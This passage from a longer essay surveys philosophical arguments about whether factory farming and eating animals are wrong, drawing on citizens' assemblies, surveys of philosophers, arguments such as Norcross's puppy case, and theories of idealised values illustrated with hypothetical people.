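Citizens' assemblies come closer to giving people time and balanced information. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, pay for them to meet over several weeks or months, and bring in experts who disagree.

The German parliament set up its first citizens' assembly in 2023, on food. The organisers balanced its 160 members by age, sex, education, region and whether they were vegetarian or vegan. The members met in person and online from September 2023 to January 2024, heard from scientists and other specialists, and gave parliament nine recommendations in February.

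Two of the assembly's nine recommendations were mainly about farm animals. The assembly wanted a compulsory label showing the conditions in which animals had lived, and a levy on consumers to pay for better conditions. It did not propose ending animal farming. Its first priority was free school lunches for all children.

The levy is more informative than the labels because the members would have to pay it themselves. Labels let Anna keep buying cheap eggs, but she can't avoid a levy by choosing a different box. After months of discussion, a group that mostly ate meat was willing to make everyone pay more so that animals could live better. Californians made a similar choice when they voted on cages, but we know much less about how carefully they had thought about it.

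We can't tell how much the deliberation contributed. The assembly had no control group, and many Germans probably already supported better conditions for farm animals. People who accept an invitation to join an assembly may also be more public-spirited than those who decline. And a group asked to advise parliament may think more like voters than like shoppers, which would make its recommendations more generous to animals regardless of the arguments it heard.

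In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, helped run a public dialogue in 2022 on editing the genes of farm animals. Participants learned how the technique works and discussed possible uses with specialists. They were more sympathetic to preventing disease than to making animals more productive, and worried that editing could prop up intensive farming. Making pigs resistant to an infection would reduce the suffering it causes, but could also let farmers keep more pigs in the same shed.

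That worry is an example of what discussion can add, because people would have simply said yes to a survey that asked only whether they support healthier pigs. However, the participants were judging a new technology, and people often distrust unfamiliar technology in food, so some of their concern for pigs may have been discomfort about eating them.

Both bodies concentrated on how animals live, and neither took the view that raising them for food had to stop. But the organisers had asked one about food policy and the other about gene editing, so this doesn't show that the members considered ending animal farming and rejected it. We would learn more from an assembly that spent several months on the moral status of animals.

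### People who reflect for a living

Moral philosophers have thought about these arguments for years, with colleagues ready to point out their mistakes. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether it is permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat animals and animal products. About 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both is permissible, 27% that eating animal products is permissible but eating animals is not (vegetarianism), and 18% that eating either is wrong (veganism).

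This is a far higher share of objectors than we would expect in the general public, given how few Americans are vegetarian, but it is far from agreement. The question was also about eating animals, not suffering, so even a philosopher who thinks factory farming is monstrous could answer that eating them is permissible. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, philosophers who write about meat widely agree that a typical North American ought to eat less from factory farms, or at least would do better to. But people who write about a topic are more likely than others to think there is a problem.

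In the same survey, about 89% of philosophers said that some cats are conscious, 65% said so of fish, 35% of flies and 24% of worms. If the same people had answered both questions, more than a third of them would have to believe that cats are conscious and that eating animals is permissible. For these philosophers, as for Aristotle, accepting that animals have experiences doesn't settle what we may do to them. Disagreement about fish and flies is more likely to depend on evidence about their brains and behaviour, so further research could still change which animals philosophers are concerned about.

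Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* summarises a 2014 study in which Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other American professors. Almost 60% of ethicists thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. The groups differed much less in what they ate. 37% of the ethicists said their last evening meal had included the meat of a mammal, as did 38% of the professors overall.

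One interpretation is that ethicists reason their way to an opinion and then ignore it. Schwitzgebel thinks people tend to behave about as well as their peers, whatever they conclude about right and wrong. On this view, an ethicist who has dinner with historians would eat much as they do. Students are in a different position because a class discussion can change their idea of what their peers do.

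Another philosopher, Eddy Nahmias, has suggested that ethicists changed their behaviour as undergraduates and that further study adds nothing. This could explain why ethicists eat like other philosophers, but unless the early change wore off, it doesn't easily explain why they also eat like chemists, most of whom presumably studied less ethics.

The result also doesn't hold everywhere. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, they again found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors in most respects. The exception was meat, which ethicists condemned eating more strongly and also reported eating less of. The American finding may therefore depend on how easy it was to avoid meat at the time, or on what other professors were eating.

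Ethicists' opinions are better evidence about reflective values than their eating habits are, but only if they formed those opinions through reflection. People who already care about animals may be more likely to study ethics. They may also be more likely to stay in the field, where vegetarian colleagues are common, while people who don't take the subject seriously might move to another area of philosophy, such as logic.

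The teaching trials help a little here, because students at Riverside chose a course without knowing that it would cover meat. In the first trial, one week of study raised the share who condemned factory-farmed meat by 14 points. The gap between ethicists and professors outside philosophy was about 40 points, so if the effect of the class lasted and nothing else contributed, it would account for roughly a third of the gap. The comparison is crude because the questions were different and a career involves far more reflection than a week. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that selection explains the whole gap.

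The gap of about 15 points between ethicists and other philosophers could exist because ethicists have read more about animals or because of the kind of people who choose ethics. The larger gap between philosophers outside ethics and other professors is harder to attribute to studying the arguments, because a logician may have read little more about animals than a chemist has. Philosophers may be unusually willing to follow an argument to an inconvenient conclusion, or they may be more left-wing than other professors. Americans who oppose animal farming also tend to be more left-wing.

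About half of philosophers still think eating animals is permissible. The field may attract people who care about animals, but this selection can't explain why philosophers disagree, because it should make them more united against eating animals than an equally thoughtful sample of the public would be.

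## Arguments from premises most people already hold

Many arguments about animals start from beliefs that nearly everybody holds, such as that it is wrong to set fire to a cat for fun. Someone can believe this and still disagree with Peter Singer about almost everything. The arguments try to show that such beliefs lead to conclusions most people reject, such as that they shouldn't buy eggs.

If such an argument works, we learn something about Anna's reflective values, because someone who reasons well notices when her beliefs conflict. But we still need to know which belief she would give up.

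### Making beliefs fit together

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method in which we compare our general principles with our judgments about particular cases and adjust both until they fit together. He called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

Suppose Anna thinks people should always keep their promises. She has promised to give her neighbour his car keys whenever he asks, and he asks for them when he is drunk. She is sure she shouldn't hand them over, so she revises the principle to allow exceptions when keeping a promise would put lives at risk. A week later she wants to cancel a visit to her aunt because she has a better invitation, and cancelling seems harmless. But she would be annoyed if anyone did it to her, and she can't think of an acceptable exception that would cover it, so this time she keeps the principle and changes her judgment about the case.

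Anna could change any of her beliefs, but she should give up the one she has least reason to hold. She can also consider where her beliefs come from, and put less trust in any she holds mainly because they suit her.

Hopster describes a simpler form of this method, *consistency reasoning*. If we judge two cases differently, we should be able to point to a morally relevant difference between them. Writers on animal ethics often compare something nearly everyone condemns with something most people accept, and challenge the reader to find such a difference.

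### Needless suffering

In *The Immorality of Eating Meat*, Engel (2000) lists 16 beliefs that he thinks his readers already hold. These include the beliefs that many animals feel pain, that it is wrong to cause them unnecessary suffering, and that even a minimally decent person would help to reduce suffering if it took very little effort. He intends his argument against eating meat to work even for readers who firmly value humans more than animals.

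Engel (2016), in *The Commonsense Case for Ethical Vegetarianism*, gives a shorter version, which also covers killing. Applied only to suffering on factory farms, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to make an animal suffer for no good reason, or to pay someone else to do it.
2. Factory farms make animals suffer.
3. Most people in rich countries could eat just as well without factory-farmed food, so they have no good reason for this suffering.
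4. So it is wrong for them to buy factory-farmed food.

Hardly anyone rejects the first step. Engel quotes two prominent opponents of animal rights in support of it. Carl Cohen says we shouldn't cause animals pain that we can't justify, and Peter Carruthers says everyone will agree it is wrong to cause suffering for no good reason.

However, people may mean different things by "needless" suffering. A farmer who opposes it may mean only that nobody should hurt a pig more than producing cheap pork requires. In the passage Engel quotes, Carruthers himself says that opinions differ about what counts as necessary. Engel answers that we have to judge the purpose as well as the means. Burning puppies is necessary if someone wants to smell them burn, but almost everybody would still condemn doing so, because the smell isn't worth the puppies' suffering. We should therefore also ask whether the taste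 of bacon is worth what the pig goes through.

In that comparison, Engel counts only the *extra* pleasure of eating meat. If beef tacos would give you ten units of pleasure and bean tostadas nine, the beef gains you one unit. This leaves out some of what people would miss, such as family recipes and eating the same Christmas dinner as everyone else. But it is hard to see how these could outweigh months of severe confinement unless a pig's suffering counts for very little.

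Engel also claims that meat is bad for people, and his evidence for this is weaker. One study he cites compared vegetarian Seventh-day Adventists, who mostly don't smoke, with Californians in general. But his argument needs only the safer claim that most people can be healthy without meat.

More seriously, the first step doesn't explain *why* needless cruelty is wrong. Engel thinks his examples show that we owe animals direct consideration. But a follower of Kant could agree that the cruelty in every example is wrong because it hardens people, and still buy caged eggs with a clear conscience, since buying them doesn't harden anyone. To persuade him, Engel would first need to show that animals matter for their own sake.

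### Fred's basement

In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) imagines a man called Fred who keeps 26 puppies in small wire cages in his basement. He mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers each one after 26 weeks. At his trial he explains that he is not a sadist. A car accident left him unable to enjoy chocolate, and the only remedy is a hormone that puppies' brains produce after long, severe suffering. One puppy supplies him for a week, and he would gladly use a kinder method if there were one.

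Norcross expects almost everyone to find Fred's defence worthless, and argues:

1. If it is wrong to torture puppies for the sake of a taste, it is wrong to support factory farming.
2. It is wrong to torture puppies for the sake of a taste.
3. So it is wrong to support factory farming.

The first step works only if there is no relevant difference between Fred and someone who knowingly buys factory-farmed meat. (Norcross excuses people who don't know how farms treat animals.) Fred hurts the puppies himself, but we would think no better of him if he were squeamish and hired someone else. He also intends their suffering, while farmers foresee it as a side effect of keeping costs down. Norcross replies with a version that seems just as bad, although the suffering is a side effect there too. Fred forces drain cleaner down the puppies' throats, and the chemical reaction, rather than the pain, produces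 the hormone.

A better defence is that Fred could save his puppies by giving up chocolate, while one shopper can't change a giant industry. Norcross's answer is the same as for cartons of eggs, that the size of the possible effect makes up for its small chance. If producers respond only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and each used to eat 25 a year, then by giving it up you have a one in 10,000 chance of preventing 250,000 chickens a year from being raised, or 25 on average.

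The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains contain a lot of waste and slack, so one person's chance of affecting production may be far smaller than this sum assumes. Whether he is right is an empirical question, and the answer affects only the shopper's share of the blame. If he is, Anna may change nothing by giving up the eggs, but keeping hens in cages is still just as bad.

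Norcross can't find any capacity, present in all puppies and absent in all farm animals, that would make puppies matter more. Fred's conduct would be no easier to justify if he chose puppies that were unusually unintelligent and disloyal. People do feel more for puppies, but feelings vary between countries and change over time. South Korea, for example, passed a law in 2024 to end its dog-meat trade. If our sympathy determined how much animals matter, a South Korean dog's pain would have become more important as public opinion changed, which is hard to believe.

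Fred's case shows that puppies matter morally, and that pigs and hens do too if nobody can find a relevant difference. It doesn't show that they matter as much as humans, since someone could condemn Fred while thinking that a person matters a thousand times as much as a puppy.

A reader can also reverse the argument and conclude that if supporting factory farming is fine, and the cases don't differ in any relevant way, then torturing puppies for a taste is fine too. Norcross calls this the Texan's challenge and says people have raised it when he presented the argument. They attributed their horror at Fred to sentiment, or said, like Kant, that a man who treats puppies that way might mistreat people.

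Both versions are valid, so the choice depends on which belief we have more reason to keep. Most people are surer about Fred than about factory farms, and they don't benefit from condemning him. A defender of farming could reply that people have eaten meat with a clear conscience for thousands of years, and that such an old and common belief deserves more trust than a reaction to a strange story. That tradition supports eating animals, but it is much older than factory farms, so it gives little support to confining animals as we do now.

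### Humans who cannot reason

Many people say that humans count for more because humans can reason and act morally. The *argument from marginal cases*, which Singer and Tom Regan both use, tests this explanation on humans who can't do these things, such as people with the most severe cognitive disabilities:

1. Some humans can't reason or act morally any better than a pig can.
2. Their suffering matters as much as anyone else's.
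3. So a being's suffering doesn't matter less because the being can't reason or act morally.
4. So a pig's suffering matters as much as similar human suffering, unless there is some other relevant difference.

Engel's and Norcross's arguments above rely only on the claim that animals count. This argument, if sound, supports the stronger claim that they count *equally*. Singer concludes that we should give equal weight to similar interests. Regan goes further and holds that any animal with desires, memories and a sense of the future has a right not to be used merely as a means, however large the benefit to others.

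Few people would reject the second step and say that a disabled child's pain matters less. Some philosophers have come close. They admit that they can find no relevant difference between certain humans and a chimpanzee, and appeal to sympathy instead. Norcross quotes Bonnie Steinbock as saying that when we consider people with severe disabilities, we think "That could be me". He answers with an imaginary birth defect that causes the same disability, but also turns children green and prevents any bond with their parents. These children would get less sympathy, but it would be monstrous to conclude that hurting them matters less.

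Cohen accepts the second step and argues that the relevant difference is between kinds of beings. In his view, the ability to make moral judgments belongs to human nature and isn't a test for each individual, so a person who lacks it through disability is still a member of the moral community. "What humans retain when disabled, animals have never had," he writes.

Norcross replies that we don't normally judge individuals by what is typical of their group. He imagines Saint Peter sending an innocent Gandhi to hell because the other four men on trial are guilty, and letting a guilty Margaret Thatcher into heaven because the other four women are innocent. Cohen could object that his argument is about human nature, not averages, and that being human isn't like belonging to a group of defendants. This objection has some force, because being unable to speak is a misfortune for a woman but not for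 a dog. That may explain why we owe the woman special help, but not why a burn should matter more when she has it than when the dog does.

Shelly Kagan has explored another possible difference, in a view he calls *modal personism*. He defines a *person* as a rational and self-aware being of any species, and suggests that a being who isn't a person but *could have been* one counts for more than a being who never could. A child who suffered brain damage at birth could have been a person, while a pig could not. If many people think this way, they are not strictly speciesists, because they would give a rational alien the same status as a rational human, and some extra weight to an alien whom an accident had prevented from becoming rational.

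One difficulty is that some severe disabilities are genetic and begin at conception, so it is unclear whether the very same child could have existed without the condition. It would be strange if how much we should mind her pain depended on the answer. Missed possibilities also don't usually give anyone a special status. For example, a woman who would have become president if a few thousand people had voted differently doesn't have a president's powers. Kagan could reply that only some missed possibilities matter, but then he needs to explain why this one does. He presented the view as worth taking seriously, without fully endorsing it.

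Norcross thinks all these replies share a deeper mistake. Rationality makes humans moral *agents*, who can have duties and deserve blame, while it makes no sense to blame a dog. Being an agent is different from being a moral *patient*, a being with moral status that others can wrong. Norcross denies that full status as a patient is a reward for being an agent. His students sometimes complain that humans carry all the moral responsibility and get no extra consideration in return. He answers that this is no more unfair than the fact that real animals are moral patients and stuffed toys are not.

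The argument from marginal cases is better at showing that the ability to reason doesn't explain the priority people give to humans than at showing that nothing does. Someone can accept everything up to the third step and reply that another relevant difference is that other humans belong to our own species.

### The human standpoint

Bernard Williams, whose story of invading aliens illustrates loyalty to humans, also had a broader argument for taking that loyalty seriously. *The Human Prejudice* discusses the old belief that humans have a special role in the scheme of things because God cares about their fate, which would make them matter absolutely. Williams thought humans had no such importance, but he also thought critics of speciesism had not fully given up the idea of an absolute point of view. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer built on Henry Sidgwick's claim that, from the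 point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. Williams denied that the universe has a point of view.

Williams argued that if there is only our own point of view, we don't need to prove that humans are better than other animals in an absolute sense. It is enough that humans matter more *to us*. His critics prefer to base moral status on properties such as rationality or sentience. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams and argues that those properties also matter only because they matter to us, so the critics' view has no firmer foundation than his.

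Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everybody's suffering equally. He thought the observer would find this unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take account of happiness too. Grau answered that no sane person could bear so much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. This may be true, but we can be impartial without such an observer. A doctor can judge which of two patients is in more pain without feeling their pain.

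*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, makes the simpler objection that people who think animals matter as much as humans are also judging from a human point of view, so they don't need a cosmic point of view to criticize giving humans priority. Williams could agree, since he thought our concern for other animals was a human disposition that we have reason to extend. But if both attitudes are human, we can't choose between them by appealing to our humanity.

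Williams never published a defence of eating meat based on his view. In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former doctoral supervisor, McMahan recalls that Williams made fun of vegetarians. McMahan, a vegetarian, was too intimidated to ask why, and for years he assumed that Williams must have good arguments. When he finally read the essay, he found it profoundly disappointing.

McMahan's main objection is that a special relationship strengthens our reasons to help someone without weakening our reasons not to harm everyone else. Similarly, a father may rescue his own child before a stranger's, but he may not lock up the stranger's child. McMahan adds that belonging to the same species is a very distant relationship, closer to sharing a nationality than to being someone's parent.

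Grau defends Williams and also finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". He wants to preserve the idea that being human can matter morally, but leaves open when and how much.

Cora Diamond made a related complaint in her 1978 essay "Eating Meat and Eating People". She was a vegetarian, but she thought Singer and Regan misdescribed how people and animals matter to us. They look for a capacity that entitles a being to consideration, and ask who has it. But concern for the interests of the dead doesn't explain why we refuse to eat them. Part of what we mean by a human being is someone who is not food. Similarly, people give a pet a name and a place in the house, and don't think of it as something to eat. Diamond thought concern for animals should grow out of ideas of this kind, such as the idea of an animal as a fellow creature who shares our mortality.

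Diamond describes many people's feelings better than Singer does, and her account explains why someone can find Singer's argument valid and remain unmoved. But it gives us little to say to a person who doesn't see pigs as fellow creatures. McMahan, quoted by Grau, asks whether our customs about the dead are evidence against his kind of theory or whether the theory is a reason to question the customs. Customs also vary, and Herodotus described people who ate their dead parents out of respect and were horrified by the idea of burning them. Diamond could reply that even they did not treat their parents as ordinary meat.

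### Rules that rational people would choose

Most of these philosophers agree that animal suffering matters in itself but disagree about how much. Carruthers denies that it matters in itself. In *The Animals Issue* (1992) he defended a form of *contractualism*, the theory that moral rules are the ones rational people would agree to live by. These people choose rules to protect their own interests, and animals take no part because they can't make or keep agreements, so the rules don't protect animals for their own sake. Carruthers can still condemn someone who burns a cat for fun, because the act shows a cruel character that may affect how that person treats other people. This objection is much weaker against farming, since a worker who cages hens to earn a living needn't be cruel.

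Infants can't make agreements either, but Carruthers replies that rational people would agree to protect all humans anyway. There is no sharp line between humans who can reason and those who can't, so a rule that excluded some humans would invite abuse, and it would cause social conflict because people love their relatives. Both are sensible reasons to protect everyone, but they justify protecting a disabled child for the sake of other people. Most of us think that torturing her would be wrong because of what it would do to *her*.

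Mark Rowlands has used contractualism to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In Rawls's version of the theory, people choose rules from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing facts about themselves such as their race, sex or wealth. This stops them from favouring themselves because of advantages they did nothing to earn. Rowlands points out that nobody earns being rational or human either. If the veil hides these facts too, the people choosing the rules might turn out to be hens, so they are unlikely to agree to rules that allow hens to be kept in cages. The rules can therefore protect animals that aren't rational, even though choosing the rules requires rationality.

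Carruthers could reply that the veil is meant to be fair to the people making the agreement. Extending it to hens assumes that we owe hens fairness, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Rowlands could reply that Carruthers has likewise assumed that we don't. Contractualism alone therefore seems unable to settle whether animals matter, though Carruthers's version is harder to reconcile with the common belief that cruelty wrongs the animal.

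### Counting animals for less

Kagan's *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) offers a different theory, in which animals matter for their own sake but moral status comes in degrees and depends on mental capacities. The same pain therefore matters more in a person than in a pig, and more in a pig than in a fish. Protection against being sacrificed for others weakens in the same order. According to Kahane and Caviola, Kagan rejects the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" because he doubts that the line between people and animals is that sharp.

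This hierarchy is close to what most people seem to think. But humans also differ in mental capacities, so it may imply that a headache matters more in a brilliant person than in a slow one, and more still in a superior alien. Kagan suggests that in practice we should use a few broad levels of status instead of measuring every individual, which would keep most humans on one level. This doesn't help much with the humans in the argument from marginal cases, which is one reason he is interested in what they could have been.

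Factory farming could be unacceptable even if animals count for much less than people, depending on how much less. Norcross put consumption at 25 chickens a year for each person who eats them. American chickens raised for meat live for about 47 days, so 25 chickens live a total of roughly 1,175 days. Suppose a chicken in a crowded shed feels about as bad as a person with flu. If its suffering counts a hundredth as much as a person's, a year of eating chicken does roughly as much harm as 12 days of flu. If it counts a thousandth as much, the figure is just over one day.

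Would you have flu for 12 days every year in order to eat chicken instead of something else? If not, then on these assumptions you can't justify eating it by saying that chickens count a hundredth as much as you do. If they count a thousandth as much, the equivalent is 1.2 days of flu, and many people might decide that eating chicken is worth that. But comparing a chicken's life to having flu is a guess, and the number of days changes in proportion to how bad that life is.

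A post on Econlib replying to the philosopher Michael Huemer objects that if animal suffering is only slightly bad, then an enormous amount of it is still not enormously bad. This would hold if slight harms to different animals didn't add up, but slight harms to different people seem to. For example, a thief who steals a penny from each of a billion people has stolen ten million pounds. The flu calculation also doesn't depend on totals across billions of animals, because it compares one person's pleasure with the suffering of the 25 chickens that person eats.

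### Three beliefs about bacon

Suppose that Anna's brother Ben believes that needless cruelty to animals is wrong, that humans come first, and that there is nothing wrong with eating bacon. These beliefs are compatible until he learns that his bacon comes from pigs that suffered for months, and accepts that he would be just as healthy without it. He then has several ways to make his beliefs consistent:

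| What Ben could do | What it would cost him |
|---|---|
| Stop eating bacon | He loses a food he loves and has to think that most people he knows are doing something wrong. |
| Buy bacon only from farms where pigs live well | He pays more, can't easily check the farm, and still has to defend the killing. |
| Say that the taste is a good enough reason | He can no longer condemn Fred for the reason most people do. |
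| Say that pigs matter less than puppies | He needs a relevant difference, and can't find one in how intelligent they are or how much they feel. |
| Say that one shopper changes nothing | He has to show that his chance of making a difference is tiny even for the size of the harm, and the farm is still wrong. |
| Give up the belief that needless cruelty is wrong | He has to accept cruelty for fun, or find another reason to condemn it. |

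Ben's belief that humans come first does little to solve the problem. It implies that he should save a person from a fire before a pig, and perhaps that he should test medicines on pigs. But bacon only gives him a slightly nicer breakfast, and to justify eating it he would need the far stronger principle that any human pleasure outweighs any animal suffering. Engel argues that nobody really believes this principle, because it would also excuse people who enjoy burning cats.

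If Ben gives up his belief about cruelty altogether, he can eat what he likes, but he also has to think that there is nothing wrong with burning a cat and that laws against it limit people's freedom for no reason. He could instead say, like Carruthers, that cruelty is wrong only because of what it reveals about people or does to them. That is less extreme, but it implies that the scalding of hens on the automated farm doesn't matter for the hens' sake.

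Engel anticipates the objection that readers can escape his argument by dropping one of their beliefs. He answers that they would have to drop several, because different sets of their beliefs lead to the same conclusion, and that giving up meat requires the smallest change. This is plausible if we count beliefs. Ben's opinion of bacon supports few of his other beliefs, while his objection to cruelty also explains why he pities injured dogs and calls the vet. But some people's opinion of meat is tied to their religion, their work or their respect for their parents, and they would have to change more.

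Buying from better farms lets Ben keep all three beliefs, as long as he limits the third to pigs that have lived well. It also fits the polls in which most people objected more to how farm animals live than to their being killed. Engel warns that labels can mislead, since "free range" poultry in the United States only needs to have had access to the outdoors, no matter how small the pen. Of Ben's options, this one changes his beliefs the least, but it would still change most of his meals. Engel estimates that someone who gave up only factory-farmed meat would give up over 90% of the meat they eat.

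### Where the disagreement remains

Norcross's argument about Fred would not apply to a farm where pigs had good lives and died without distress. Engel has a separate argument for this case. He thinks his readers believe that, other things equal, it is worse to kill a conscious animal than a plant. He borrows an example from Andrew Tardiff, in which scientists could run an equally useful experiment by killing either a dog or a plant. Nearly everyone would choose the plant. Since we can eat plants instead of animals, Engel concludes that we shouldn't kill animals for food, even if they have lived well.

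Ben could answer that other things aren't equal. Farmers breed pigs only because people buy pork, so the pig would never have had its good life if nobody did. Regan would reply that giving someone life doesn't entitle you to end it, and that parents may not kill their children on these grounds. But this comparison works only if a pig has the same kind of claim to go on living as a child. Singer, who thinks death is usually much less bad for animals, doubts that it does. So even philosophers who agree about cages still dispute whether painless killing is wrong.

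They also disagree about whether similar suffering matters equally in humans and animals. Hopster thinks Singer's principle that it does has the advantage, because it fits values people already hold, such as fairness and non-discrimination. Giving pain more weight because a human feels it sounds too much like giving it more weight because a white man feels it. That is a good reason to start with equality and ask anyone who departs from it to justify doing so. But people also value loyalty, and someone could keep a modest priority for humans in reflective equilibrium without being confused or ignorant. The argument from marginal cases makes that priority harder to maintain, since it rules out the most popular explanation for it.

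Philosophers agree far more widely that animal suffering counts for something in itself. Kagan, Williams and Diamond all disagree with Singer about how humans and animals compare, but they can all accept that it is bad for a hen to suffer in a cage, and that this is a reason to let her out. Even Cohen, who wants scientists to use more animals, accepts a duty not to cause them pain that we can't justify. Carruthers is one of the few contemporary philosophers who have defended the view that animal suffering doesn't count in itself. Anna could adopt that view and keep buying the eggs, but she would have to stop thinking that the cages are wrong because of what they do to the hens.

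## What it means to idealise a person's values

Anna could make her beliefs about hens consistent in several ways, so her reflective values can't be just whatever she would believe after changing her mind. A head injury or a persuasive cult leader might change her mind too, but we wouldn't learn from either what she values now. Philosophers who write about *idealised values* try to say which changes would be improvements. They list the faults in people's present attitudes, imagine the same people without those faults, and ask what they would want.

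### From the ideal observer to the practical point of view

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any *ideal observer* would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine everyone's experience. He is consistent and calm, has no personal stake in the outcome, and is otherwise a normal human being. These traits prevent most of the errors a judge can make. But the observer isn't Anna, and he may approve of something she wouldn't want, just as a fair judge may make a ruling that neither party to a dispute wants.

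In 1979, Richard Brandt called a person's desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to logic and the relevant facts, with nobody praising, blaming or pressuring the person. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If his aversion would fade once he had reminded himself often enough that most dogs are harmless, it is irrational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted that some very odd desires might survive this process.

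Peter Railton noticed that a fully informed version of a person may need different things from the actual person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew everything might not be thirsty, so we should ask what he would want the *actual* Lonnie to want, which is water or something like it. Railton meant this as an account of what is good for a person, so we have to extend it to cover what a person values. If worrying about the hens makes Anna miserable, it might be good for her to forget about them, but she could still value their release.

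Michael Smith also used an informed adviser in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and required the adviser's desires to fit together and support each other. He then made the much bolder claim that when we say someone has a reason to do something, we assume that *all* fully rational advisers would agree about what to do in her circumstances. On his view, if they wouldn't agree, there are no such reasons.

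Sharon Street doesn't rely on this assumption. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defines *constructivism* by the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values things, and argues that philosophers have been wrong to define it by the procedures it uses. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) takes its core to be that claims about what we ought to do are true because of our practical commitments. If Anna values her health and smoking would ruin it, it follows from her own standpoint that she has a reason to stop, even if she hasn't noticed. Someone with different values may have different reasons without either of them having made a mistake.

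### Two people, the same corrections

Suppose Clara and David both eat ordinary bacon and eggs from caged hens. Clara's firmest moral belief is that needless suffering is wrong. David's is that his own kind comes first, and he has never asked whether animals matter at all once people's needs are met. We can apply the corrections these theories recommend to both of them, one at a time, and see what changes.

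New facts about *what animals feel* may change surprisingly little. Like most people in the polls, Clara and David already think that hens feel pain. If Clara is 95% sure, becoming certain would increase the suffering she expects a cage to cause by only about 5%. She has more to learn about less familiar animals. If new evidence took her from 20% to 80% confidence that shrimps suffer, she would expect four times as much suffering on a shrimp farm. Evidence could also make her doubt that shrimps feel anything, or suggest that hens mind some kinds of confinement less than she supposed. None of this would change David's ranking much, because he holds it even though he thinks hens feel pain.

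Facts about *how farms treat animals* should matter more, because so many buyers wrongly believe that their own meat and eggs come from humane farms. Once Clara learns how the hens that lay her eggs live, and accepts that she could eat just as well without the cages, the principle she already holds implies that the cages are wrong. David may also turn against the farms, but perhaps only because crowded animals can breed new strains of flu and farmers' use of antibiotics makes the drugs less effective for people. Solving both problems would remove that objection but not Clara's.

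*Consistency* requires Clara to treat pigs like puppies unless she can find a relevant difference. She would probably extend her concern to pigs, since giving up her concern for puppies would mean giving up her firmest belief. It is harder to show that David is inconsistent. If we ask him whether clever aliens who put their own kind first would be entitled to farm humans, he can answer that they would have their reasons for farming us and we would have excellent reasons for fighting them. That view is bleak but consistent. He has more trouble if he owns a dog and thinks that a stranger who kicked it would wrong *the dog*, because he then accepts that at least one animal matters for its own sake and needs to explain why a pig doesn't.

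Next, suppose both of them become *vividly acquainted* with life in a cage, as far as a human can. Clara may find that she had underestimated how bad it is. David may be moved too, since most people are when they see an animal in pain. But knowing exactly how pain feels doesn't logically commit anyone to minding it. A sadist, for example, wants to know how much his victim suffers. In the second teaching trial at Riverside, watching a film of farms had no detectable effect on students' opinions, though those who saw it seemed to buy less meat.

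Vividness can also mislead. If you watched a video of a sensible operation beforehand, you might refuse to have it. A fair exercise would therefore have to include the family that can't afford more expensive eggs as well as the hen. Brandt also wanted the exposure to be repeated, which can dull a reaction as well as strengthen it. A slaughterhouse worker sees more animals die in a week than most campaigners do in a lifetime. If he has stopped minding, he may have got over his squeamishness, or he may have lost the ability to notice something important, and we can't tell which from how much he has seen.

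Clara's *self-interest* is easy to remove. When she stops counting the money she saves, her objection to cages gets firmer. David can give up his personal stake too. He could become a vegetarian, expect no benefit from medical research, and still think that scientists should test drugs on monkeys before people. He is loyal to a group, and he can stay loyal to it after giving up his own share of the benefits.

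Even Firth's observer might agree with David. Firth ruled out attachments that can be described only with a name or a word such as "my", so his observer can't favour humans as "my kind". But "human" is a general description that anyone could use, and the observer is otherwise a normal human being, so he could easily favour humans. A stricter theorist might remove every preference that benefits the judge's own group, but that would remove what David is surest of, and the resulting person's values would tell us little about David.

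The last part is *their own ideals*, the sort of people they want to be. Clara wants to be kinder than she is. David admires loyalty, but he might also dislike the thought of being callous, which would give him some reason to care about the hens that his loyalty does not. Ideals can also count against concern for animals. A farmer's son may feel sorry for the pigs and wish he were as unsentimental as his father.

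It isn't obvious that a person's ideals should win these conflicts. In his essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a woman who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most of us would say her better self is the one without the spite. Carlsmith asks why, when the spite and the wish to be rid of it are both just desires. If we side with the wish because it is nicer, we are using our own values to decide what hers are.

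### Where Clara and David agree

They would both condemn cruelty for fun, provided David gives animals any weight. They might also agree about cages, even if David ranks people far above hens. Suppose he counts a hen's suffering at a thousandth of a person's, and thinks it worth spending $50,000 to spare a stranger a year as miserable as a hen's year in a cage. Sparing the hen that year is then worth $50 to him, and in California in 2018 it cost about $34. If he counted her suffering at a ten-thousandth, sparing her would be worth only $5 to him, so he would not pay for it.

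So putting humans first is compatible with opposing cages over a wide range of weights, and David could change his mind about eggs without adopting Peter Singer's views. They could still disagree about painful experiments that might cure a human disease, or about how many burned pigs should get the painkiller before one burned person does. Clara's principle doesn't settle these cases either, because she still has to decide which suffering is needless. It also doesn't settle the case of a pig that lives well and dies painlessly.

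If David gives animals no weight at all, none of the corrections is certain to make him care about them. He can learn what hens go through and still not mind. Making his values consistent won't lead him to care about hens unless he already cares about some animal for its own sake. He may well change his mind when he meets a hen, but if he doesn't, it is hard to say what mistake he has made.

### Would everyone agree in the end?

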